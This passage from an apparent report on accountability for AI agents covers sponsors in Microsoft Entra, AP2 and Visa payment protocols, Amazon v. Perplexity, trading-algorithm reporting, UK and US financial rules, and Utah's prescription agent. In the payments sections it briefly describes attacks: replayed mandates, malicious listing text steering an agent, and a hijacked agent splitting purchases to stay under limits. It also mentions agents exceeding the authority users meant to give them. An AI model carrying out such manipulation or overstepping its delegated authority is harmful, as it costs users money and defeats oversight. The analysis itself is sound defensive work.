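A named sponsor like Ortiz knows why the agent exists and can say whether its behaviour is normal, but her name is the part of the record most likely to go out of date. If the sponsor is a team, the record stays valid after she resigns. But when a warning goes to twelve billing clerks, each may assume that another will deal with it. In Entra, every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's powers, so any of the twelve could also disable the agent.

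The directory can keep a group's membership current by applying a rule, such as "everyone in the billing department". Even then, Microsoft says a change may take up to 24 hours to affect a sponsor's permissions, so a new clerk might be unable to stop a misbehaving agent on her first day.

Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent, including at most five groups, so the clinic can name both a person and a team. It should probably name one person, with a small team as co-sponsor. The person reviews the agent, and the team can stop it when she is away or has left. When sponsorship passes to a manager, the manager should have to accept it, and the agent should lose its access if nobody accepts within a few weeks. Shared sponsorship doesn't work for the renewal agent's clinical duties, because a team can't hold a medical licence and Dr Hale has to be listed by name.

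Microsoft also lets software act as a technical owner, which is convenient for routine maintenance. The clinic then needs a person responsible for that software, because otherwise the agent can be traced only to another program.

The number of agents may matter more than whether the sponsor is a person or a team. Microsoft expects customers to have thousands or even millions of agents and says that manual oversight of so many is impossible, yet it wants a human sponsor for every one. With 5,000 agents and 50 sponsors, each sponsor has 100 agents, and reviewing each for five minutes a quarter would take a little over eight hours, which is feasible. With a million agents and the same 50 sponsors, each would have 20,000, and the reviews would take about 1,670 hours, more than three times the working hours in a quarter. At that scale, a sponsor can realistically answer only for the blueprint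 and rules that its agents share, and a sponsor's name on an individual agent is very weak evidence that anyone has reviewed it.

### What the pharmacist can see

Any employee with an Entra account can look up the clinic's agents and see their owners, sponsors and permissions, but the pharmacist who receives a request from the renewal agent has no such account. She can phone the clinic, and a good directory will help whoever answers find the right person quickly. But she has to know which organisation to call and trust it to answer honestly. Even if the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had belonged to a company with a complete directory, he would not have known which company to ask.

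Directories at different organisations can be connected through a shared supplier. The software company that makes the renewal agent could offer its blueprint to many clinics, each of which would have its own agent identities in its own directory. If the company found a serious fault, it could disable the blueprint everywhere at once. This would protect patients, but it might also stop agents at clinics where nothing had gone wrong. The pharmacy would not be part of this arrangement unless it was also a customer.

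If the clinic published its whole directory, attackers could use the list of agents, permissions and sponsors to work out whom to deceive. The clinic could instead publish the agent's identifier and a monitored contact address, and keep the sponsor's name private.

NIST has left most of this problem for later. The concept paper keeps external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first stage, on the grounds that companies have more control over agents in their own systems. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that a business dealing with the public has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on giving agents their own means of authentication tied to a user's identity, but NIST says that work is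 in its early phases.

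## Payments: signed mandates and approved shopping agents

An online store normally assumes that the customer pressed "buy" herself. When an agent does it, the store and the customer's bank need other evidence that she agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. Stores can use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to identify agents that Visa has approved. Both protocols depend on the store's cooperation, and Amazon has gone to court over an agent that shopped on its site without the company's permission.

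### What the customer signs

AP2 divides a purchase into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the store. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, often the customer's digital wallet, and to the companies that process the payment. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets the agent draft both mandates but requires a "trusted surface" to show them to the customer and get her consent. A trusted surface is a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, such as a page in her bank's app.

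If the customer is present, the agent fills a cart and the store signs it. Both mandates then include a hash of the signed cart. Changing the price or the item would change the hash, so a thief who stole the Payment Mandate could not use it for another cart. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online checkout, explains that the signature on the customer's side also covers the store's signature.

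If the customer won't be present for the purchase, she approves limits instead of a cart. The limits go into "open" mandates, and the agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular purchase. The open mandates identify that key, so another agent can't use stolen copies of them. The store and the credential provider check that the purchase is within the limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either can also return an error that brings the customer back to approve the final cart herself.

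The customer may not have a signing key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives her a digital credential, and her wallet uses it to sign. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after getting her consent. The second arrangement is simpler for customers, but each store has to decide which agent companies to trust.

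### Buying shoes for under $120

Suppose a customer wants running shoes for under $120 and gives her agent 24 hours to find them.

1. At 10:00 on Monday, the agent drafts two open mandates. She reads them on the trusted surface and approves them with her fingerprint.
2. At 18:00, a store offers one of the models for $114 plus $8 delivery. The total of $122 is too high, so the agent waits.
3. At 07:30 on Tuesday, the store cuts the price to $109. The total is now $117, and the store signs a cart for that amount.
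4. The agent signs two closed mandates containing the hash of the cart.
5. The credential provider checks the limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The store checks that the product and the store itself are on the customer's lists. Its payment processor takes the $117, and the store and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

| | Open mandates, Monday 10:00 | Closed mandates, Tuesday 07:30 |
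|---|---|---|
| Goods | One pair of either of two models | One pair of the blue model |
| Store | Either of two named stores | The store that signed the cart |
| Amount | At most 11,999 cents | 11,700 cents |
| Card | Card ending 4242 | Card ending 4242 |
| Expiry | Tuesday 10:00 | Optional |
| Signed by | Customer's wallet or agent company | Agent |

AP2's standard conditions identify goods by product code, so the agent has to turn "running shoes" into a list of acceptable models before the customer approves anything. The expiry time is optional even for open mandates, although AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. In the documentation's example, a $199 pair of trainers, the permission lasts one hour.

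The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the store does not normally receive. This helps the customer, because a store that knew her limit would have less reason to offer the shoes for $109. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a store that processes its own payments might see the limit.

The limit could also be misread because AP2 is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is "100.50". If a credential provider followed the example and read 11999 as dollars, the customer's limit of $119.99 would become $11,999.

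### Disputing the charge

After the purchase, several parties should have evidence of what happened.

| Party | Records it may be able to supply | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, through her agent | Both mandates and both receipts | Her limits, the final cart and the payment |
| Store | Checkout Mandate and its receipt | Goods and terms of sale |
| Bank, through the credential provider or card network | Payment Mandate and its receipt | Amount, payee and card |

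If her statement shows a charge of $135, the bank can compare it with the $117 in the closed Payment Mandate, which is strong evidence for her. If the store sent the wrong model, the bank also needs the Checkout Mandate. The bank could use the cart hash in the Payment Mandate to request the matching record from the store or the agent, but AP2 does not yet define an automatic way to do this. The signed cart may also help with returns, since AP2's example cart includes a 30-day return policy. The mandates are much less useful if the shoes never arrive, because the receipts show only that the store accepted the order.

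An investigator has to verify the signatures again, recompute the cart's hash and match each receipt to its closed mandate. According to AP2, the records can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That claim is too strong for purchases made in the user's absence, because this customer saw her limits but not the cart. The specification also leaves open how long each party must keep its records. If the company behind the agent closes, the customer might lose her copies.

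### Using a mandate twice

If the store's server is slow, the agent may send its request again. Both requests have a valid signature, so a system that checks only signatures could sell the customer two pairs of shoes. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, along with cases where someone redirects a valid mandate to a different store or task.

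Their system adds two checks before a payment goes through. It records a single-use number from each mandate and rejects any later request with the same number. It also computes a hash of details such as the task, agent, store and scope, and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate.

In simulations, a basic verifier that checked signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks because it had no way of detecting them. The new system stopped all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. The more useful finding is that its checks still worked and stayed fast when many requests arrived at once, taking about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. The simulations can't show how often real customers would face such attacks.

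*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AP2 version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay and support for purchases in the user's absence. However, some of the protection depends on the agent, which must not reuse an open mandate for another purchase until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and card networks may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

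This is an odd choice for a protocol whose documentation tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could try to buy a $117 pair from each of the two stores, and each purchase would be within the $120 limit. The documentation suggests that ordinary code could check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Requiring the credential provider to refuse the second purchase would be safer.

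Other payment systems have the same weakness. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) examines x402, a standard that agents can use for cryptocurrency payments. The seller's web server may deliver the service several times for a payment that the blockchain accepts only once. *APEX* (2026) proposes marking a payment token as consumed after its first use, so that a second use fails even if the signature is still valid.

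Single-use checks don't help if something misleads the agent before anyone signs. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that merchants fully control some of the text in the product listings that an agent ranks. Malicious text in a listing could therefore steer the agent's choice, as the hidden text did in the flight example.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of set-up. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so they built a test system, on which they demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats and ways to reduce the risks. According to AP2's documentation, customers will delegate purchases to agents in the "near future". There is therefore little real-world evidence yet on whether mandates reduce fraud or help to settle disputes.

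### What a mandate proves

A valid mandate shows that someone with a particular key signed particular terms, and that nobody has changed them since. It may not show when the terms were signed, because AP2 makes the creation time optional. The proof fails if the agent can access its provider's signing key, because the agent could then approve its own limits.

The signature can't show who was holding the phone. Anyone who knows the customer's passcode, such as a thief or her teenage son, might be able to approve a mandate. Banks already face this problem with ordinary phone payments. AP2 lets the trusted surface attach signs of possible fraud to a Payment Mandate, but this is optional too.

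Proving that the customer understood the terms is harder still, because the agent wrote them and she may have approved a list of product names without noticing that one was a trail shoe. The signed mandate gives only part of the protection that AP2's documentation claims against purchases an agent "hallucinates". Its limits prevent a $500 mistake, but if the agent lists the wrong product and she approves it, the mandate becomes evidence against her. Aviv and colleagues require systems to enforce the limits without assuming that the limits express what the user wanted.

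When an agent buys something for a company, the employee who authorised it may no longer have the right to spend the company's money. Blackburn and colleagues point out that the agent can still produce a valid signature in this case. They propose checking the employee's authority at the time of payment, because a mandate signed weeks earlier can't show whether the employee still has it.

AP2 leaves card networks to set their own rules on who bears a loss, and its stated aim is to give them evidence that helps them do so. If a network treated a valid mandate as conclusive, a customer whose phone had been stolen could be worse off than with an ordinary card payment, because the store could produce a signed document. A fairer rule would treat the mandate as good evidence of the amount and the goods, but as much weaker evidence that the customer made or understood the request.

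### Visa's approved agents

AP2 tries to limit what even an untrusted agent can do, and leaves decisions about which agents to admit to other systems. Visa starts by approving agents and listing their public keys. An approved agent then signs its requests to merchants. Each signature is valid for only one merchant and a short time, much like the signed messages in World's AgentKit.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* explain that a store checks a request by reconstructing the text the agent signed and verifying the signature with the agent's public key. The store can also leave this check to a company that handles its web traffic, such as Cloudflare, which worked with Visa on the system. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that websites used to identify agents by their network address and the name their software gave, both of which are easy to fake.

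VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information in an agent's request to a store. The first shows that the agent is trusted and is there to look up or buy a product. The second shows whether the customer already has an account with the store, which could help the store apply a loyalty discount. The third is optional and contains payment details.

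A store that received the shoe order this way would know that Visa had approved the agent and might recognise the customer. The signature wouldn't prove that she had agreed to pay up to $119.99 or wanted the blue model. A mandate would supply that proof, so a store could sensibly use both systems.

Visa's list has the same weakness as other registries. A hijacked agent would still pass the check until somebody noticed and Visa removed the agent's key, and a store using an old copy of the list would keep accepting the agent even after that.

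### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

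On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused her order before it took effect.

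On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but according to the description the court accepted, those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant was a tool and the customer was the one accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

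Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on agents under this law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then went back to the lower court. In an amended complaint reported on 21 September, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's systems directly, contrary to what Perplexity had told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove this, the appeals ruling may no longer fit the facts.

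The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorisation under the hacking laws. The court did not weigh the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal, so the ruling does not establish that a customer's permission is enough. A company whose agent logs in to customers' accounts from the company's own servers might get a different result. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no broader rule on liability for agents.

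Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service and try to block agents by technical means, as it did with Meta's agent, Muse, in September. A customer's permission may therefore protect an agent's developer from one kind of lawsuit without giving the agent any right to use the store.

There are reasonable arguments for and against letting stores ban shopping agents. A customer can already ask a friend to place an order for her, and a store that bans agents may be protecting its advertising more than its customers. But the store has to deal with fraud and mistaken orders, and an agent that sends screenshots of an account page elsewhere may expose private information. A sensible compromise would let customers use agents for ordinary purchases on their own accounts if the agents identified themselves, and let stores refuse agents that caused harm.

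A signed mandate would not have resolved this dispute, because it proves that the customer gave permission, and Amazon objected that it had not given its own. AP2 also requires the store to sign the cart, so the protocol can't force an unwilling store to sell. A signature like the ones in Visa's system could have addressed Amazon's complaint that Comet hid what it was doing, but it would also have made Comet easier to block.

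## Finance: who answers for an automated decision

Online stores and AI companies are still arguing about whether shopping agents must identify themselves, but investment firms in the European Union have had to identify their trading algorithms to regulators since January 2018, under the financial market rules known as MiFID II. The firm must send its national regulator a report by the end of the working day after a trade. The report includes one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that executed the trade. Regulators use these codes to look for insider dealing and other market abuse. US and UK rules put more weight on individuals. US brokerage firms must register the people who design trading algorithms, and UK firms must make named executives responsible for areas of their business.

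### How a trade report identifies an algorithm

Field 57 of the report identifies whoever decided to buy or sell an investment. Field 59 identifies whoever decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange.

The code for a person comes from a national identifier. For a German citizen, it combines the country code, the date of birth and the first five letters of each name. The firm creates its own code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm. Each set of computer code or trading strategy needs a different one, which the firm must use consistently and never give to another algorithm.

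Guidelines from ESMA (2016), the EU's securities regulator, explain when each field applies. In the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a firm trading with its own money normally has to fill in field 57, because it is putting that money at risk. The firm leaves the field empty if a client makes the investment decision. Field 59 must always be filled in, so a firm whose client also dictated how to carry out the trade enters "NORE".

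Suppose a German trading firm has an algorithm that compares the prices of related shares. On 2 December 2026, the algorithm decides to buy 2,000 shares in a carmaker with the firm's money. Anna Klein, a trader, chooses the exchange and the moment to buy. At €41.20 each, the shares cost €82,400. These are the main entries in the report:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Executing entity | The firm's 20-character LEI | Which company traded |
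| 28. Date and time | 2026-12-02T10:14:07Z | When |
| 29. Trading capacity | DEAL | With the firm's own money |
| 30 and 33. Quantity and price | 2000; 41.20 | How much |
| 36. Venue | XETR | The Xetra exchange in Frankfurt |
| 57. Investment decision | PAIRS07V3 | The algorithm, version 3 |
| 58. Branch supervising the decision-maker | Empty | Applies only to people |
| 59. Execution | DE19850314ANNA#KLEIN | Anna Klein, born 14 March 1985 |
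| 60. Branch supervising the executor | DE | Germany |

The report gives the country of the branch that supervises Klein but contains nothing about who supervises PAIRS07V3.

### From the code to a person

If the regulator suspects that the algorithm is manipulating prices, it has to ask the firm what "PAIRS07V3" means. The firm should be able to answer because a second set of rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires it to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Someone chosen by senior management has to authorise any new algorithm or substantial update. The firm also has to record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when.

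The regulator might learn that Ms Vogel's desk runs the algorithm, Mr Brandt wrote version 3 and Dr Roth authorised it on 9 November. Firms that trade at very high speed also include the code in their records of individual orders. The FCA's *ANNEX II Content and format of order records*, the UK version of this requirement, requires those records to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

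This arrangement resembles the intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed for agent IDs, because the names stay private until someone with legal authority asks for them. Its weakness is that the firm being investigated holds the names. The firm also chooses the code that goes into each report, and a regulator's computer can't detect from the format that a trade labelled PAIRS07V3 came from a different algorithm.

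### When the algorithm is a general-purpose agent

PAIRS07V3 follows the same rules until somebody changes them. Suppose the firm replaces it with a language-model agent and tells the agent to find undervalued European shares, spending up to €1 million a day. On Monday the agent buys after reading company accounts, and on Tuesday it sells because of news about a strike. Its software is the same on both days, but its strategy has arguably changed.

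The reporting rules don't make clear whether the agent needs a new code on Tuesday. A single permanent code would lead the regulator to group together trades that have little in common, but if the code changed with every change of approach, the regulator might not notice that one agent was behind all of them. It would be better to use a permanent code followed by a number for the current combination of model, instructions and permissions, much like the system and instance identifiers that Chan and colleagues suggested. Both parts would fit into 50 characters.

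Changes to an AI agent are also harder to trace to a person. Mr Brandt wrote version 3 of the old algorithm, but if an AI company updates the agent's model overnight, nobody at the trading firm has written or approved the change. The firm can insist on a fixed model version and review each update. Even then, the agent may behave differently because of something it has read or stored in memory. Investigators can rerun PAIRS07V3 with the same prices and expect the same decision, whereas a language model may give a different answer the second time. The firm therefore needs to keep a record of what the agent read and which tools it used when it made the trade.

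Adding a human approver could make the report less informative. When several people make a decision together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set in advance. If the agent recommends 300 trades in a morning and Klein clicks "approve" on each, the firm might put her code in field 57, and the regulator would see 300 human decisions.

### Registration and supervision in the United States

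Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, has required some of the people behind trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam on trading rules. The requirement covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares or convertible bonds, and anyone who supervises or directs this work from day to day. A junior programmer who only writes code to someone else's specification does not have to register. The aim is to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and the software well enough to judge whether the algorithm will comply with the law.

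The EU's codes connect an algorithm to a trade, but they don't show that a person is qualified. FINRA's registration does show this, but an investigator can't tell from a registered designer's name which algorithm placed a particular order.

An employee could design a trading strategy for a general-purpose agent by writing a page of instructions in English, and that employee should probably register. The engineers who trained the underlying model work for another company, and the rule does not cover them. If the agent changes its own strategy, no human has made the modification. It would then make sense to register whoever sets the agent's goals and limits, but the rule was written for human designers and does not address this case.

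FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, also focuses on people. A firm must have a system for supervising everyone associated with it, written procedures, and a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) for each type of business. An agent cannot register or take an exam, so the firm has to supervise it through the employees who use it and the business it affects. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that FINRA holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences.

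FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It then published a blog post by a senior executive, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) covered on 27 January. In the post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. He lists trade execution among the uses that firms are beginning to explore. The post creates no new requirements, and Ruppert says that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

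In its next oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA was more cautious about agents' access to systems. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A firm that followed the last suggestion could not use an agent to execute trades. The suggestions are not binding, and firms that let agents trade still have to work out how the registration and supervision rules apply.

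The report also describes criminals who log in as registered representatives and trade through every account those representatives handle. The records then attribute the trades to a qualified, registered person who did not make them. The same problem arises without any crime when a firm lets an agent use a representative's login, because the records attribute the agent's actions to the representative.

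US banks have even less specific guidance. Guda and colleagues note that in April 2026 federal bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models but excluded generative and agentic AI. They described these systems as new and rapidly evolving, and left each bank to handle them through its general risk management.

### Named executives in the United Kingdom

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes each senior manager responsible for an area of business rather than a piece of software. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator normally approves the appointment. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can take action against the manager personally. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a bad outcome alone is not enough,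 because the regulator has to consider whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Several managers may answer for the same agent. Both regulators have rejected a separate senior role for AI. The head of operations usually runs a firm's technology and the head of risk oversees its risk controls, but Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other executives could use this to escape responsibility. If an agent wrongly refuses insurance claims, the executive in charge of claims may have to answer for it too. A statement of responsibilities therefore identifies a responsible person even when nobody has registered the agent. This is an advantage over a registry of agents, but the statement doesn't show which agents that person is responsible for.

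Addleshaw Goddard gives the hard example of a manager who introduces an AI tool that did well in tests, after advisers warn that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The average time to reach a decision falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5%, or 500 out of 10,000 customers, the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

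Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. Since then the regulator has added guidance and left the regime's basic structure alone:

- In the summer, the Mills Review, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, concluded that the overall framework "remains sound", as Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports. Freshfields (2026) adds that the review expects the Senior Managers regime to come under more pressure as AI acts with greater autonomy.
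- On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including on governance and accountability (LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026)). The FCA updated this page, FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), on 1 December.
- On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology companies that want to offer agents.

In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The November page is clearer about who is responsible. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the duty to comply stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether they built or bought the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls it needs.

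The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent. The FCA leaves the choice of method to firms, which could rely partly on signed delegation or payment mandates.

Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that the FCA also wants firms to notify it of appointments to some senior roles instead of seeking its approval. This would save time, but only the firm would then have checked the people named on the record. Lawyers have warned that unsuitable people could be appointed.

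### Proving a person's role in a company

A bank that hears from a company's agent needs to know whether the person behind the agent works there and may commit the company's money. The legal entity identifier (LEI), a code for a company or other organisation that appeared in the sample trade report, could provide part of the answer. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the issuers and publishes the records, which include each organisation's official name and address. Because the codes are public, an LEI alone does not authenticate a company.

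GLEIF's verifiable version, the vLEI, adds a chain of digital signatures. Suppose a food company's finance director wants an agent to exchange up to £200,000 for euros.

1. GLEIF authorises an issuer and signs a credential for it.
2. The issuer checks the company and the people representing it, then signs a credential containing the company's LEI.
3. The issuer checks the finance director's identity and position and signs a credential linking her name, her role and the company. For less formal roles, such as a buyer, the company can issue the credential itself.
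4. The finance director signs a permission for the agent's key, with the £200,000 limit and an expiry date.

The first three steps make up the vLEI system, and the fourth is ordinary signed delegation. The bank can check this chain back to GLEIF much as the airline checked the traveller's tokens. This gives it good evidence that the company's finance director authorised this agent, even if the bank has never dealt with either of them. In the scheme by South and colleagues, the user's ID token would normally show only who she was.

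A job title doesn't show how much its holder may spend. If the company's board requires two signatures above £100,000, the bank could verify the whole chain and still accept an instruction the director had no right to give. As with company payment mandates, the bank also has to recheck her role at each transaction, in case she has left.

Using these credentials for agents is a recent idea. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) names GLEIF among several organisations working on ways to verify agents' authority and obtain human approval. The vLEI looks more useful for dealings between companies than for consumers, who have no corporate role to prove.

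### What happened in one credit business

Guda and colleagues describe agents that checked the identity of people applying for a US consumer credit product. A coordinating agent sent work to others that verified documents, fetched credit-bureau data and looked up company policy. It then recommended approving or rejecting the applicant, or referring the case to a human. About four in five cases finished the same day, compared with two or three days under the old process.

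The account covers a single deployment at an unnamed institution. Its three authors took part in the deployment, and the institution's audit records are confidential. Their published software runs on invented data, so nobody can use it to check what happened in production. The account still deserves some weight because much of it describes things that went wrong.

The institution's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description and could not limit a credential to one agent's task. The agents therefore received service accounts with far more access than they needed. Reviewers later found permissions that no job role justified. The study reports no misuse, but in a regulated business the excess access was itself an audit failure. An auditor wants proof that the agent could not have exceeded its task, and a log showing only that it did not is weaker evidence.

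The records also left it ambiguous which agent had made a decision, though nobody seems to have disputed this. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific main reasons. When one agent relied on information that another had fetched, it was hard to say which of them had produced the reason. The logs were detailed enough for fixing bugs, but they didn't include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not find the steps that had led to the refusal.

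The team fixed this by requiring every tool call to carry the case number. They had to alter and retest each tool, but internal auditors could then reconstruct the sequence of tool calls for any case. Guda and colleagues also prove that an automatic check of the log can determine whether a case met their five conditions, such as using only permitted tools and the current policy. The proof assumes that every action goes through the logged route, that the permission settings are correct and that nobody can alter the log. They acknowledge that a case can pass the check and still contain the wrong decision.

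Their most interesting failure had no obvious culprit. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept demanding it until a human approved the new policy document. Internal auditors noticed the problem, but the system's own monitoring missed it. The compliance team had done its part, the approval step was a deliberate safeguard, and the agents followed the latest approved policy. An investigator can use a case number to find the outdated document, but not to learn whose job it was to manage the delay. Under the UK regime, the executive in charge of credit applications would probably have had to explain it. Making someone responsible for a whole area helps here, because problems often arise in the handoff between two people who have each done their own job.

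### Scapegoats and control

The main objection to naming an individual is that she may be blamed for a system she could not control. Legal experts warn in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) that gaps in the UK rules could leave managers liable for AI failures. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. Addleshaw Goddard adds that a thorough investigation may be unrealistic when a supplier keeps its model secret. A firm could then buy an agent that nobody there understands, make an executive responsible for it, and dismiss her when it fails.

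The reply is that personal liability gives a senior manager a reason to demand control before she agrees. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* argues that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves. They may delegate to staff, suppliers and complex technology if they can show that they oversee the work. PA Consulting advises firms on such matters, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as manageable, but its account of how the regime applies to other technology is fair.

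There is some evidence that liability changes behaviour. Ropes & Gray reports that uncertainty about accountability has led some UK firms to hold back from using outside AI tools that make decisions about customers. These firms apparently considered who would be responsible before adopting the tools. This doesn't show that customers benefited, because the firms may have rejected useful tools along with dangerous ones.

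In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. He had the authority to demand that evidence, and the fine was for failing to do so rather than for the breakdown itself. It would be harder to hold an executive responsible for an agent that behaved unpredictably after thorough testing.

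The reply is convincing for executives who can refuse a deployment, pay for monitoring and switch the agent off. It is much weaker for Klein, who approves 300 trades in a morning and cannot change the agent or slow it down. Naming her would protect the people who designed her job. EU law partly recognises this problem. Guda and colleagues cite a provision of the AI Act that requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty applies from December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness.

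A record of responsibility should therefore identify the responsible person and show what she was able to do. It could include the date she last tested the off switch, the version she approved and the warnings she received. In Addleshaw Goddard's example, a manager who learned of the failures on the third day and stopped the tool that afternoon would have a strong defence, but one who ignored complaints for two months would not. The record should also include any request the responsible person made for more staff or better monitoring, and the name of anyone who refused it.

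## Medicine: who answers for an automated prescription

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme in which an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Each renewal still names a human prescriber, but the state has promised not to discipline doctors whose only involvement was being named. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials consider this the first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's agent is a real counterpart to the clinic's renewal agent, and the state has published the contract and some early results.

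### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Utah and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, although its title is *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It lists 192 medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs, which have extra federal restrictions because people may abuse them.

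1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me. The check has to meet NIST's second level of identity assurance, which requires evidence such as an identity document.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with her verified identity.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician.
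4. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
5. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

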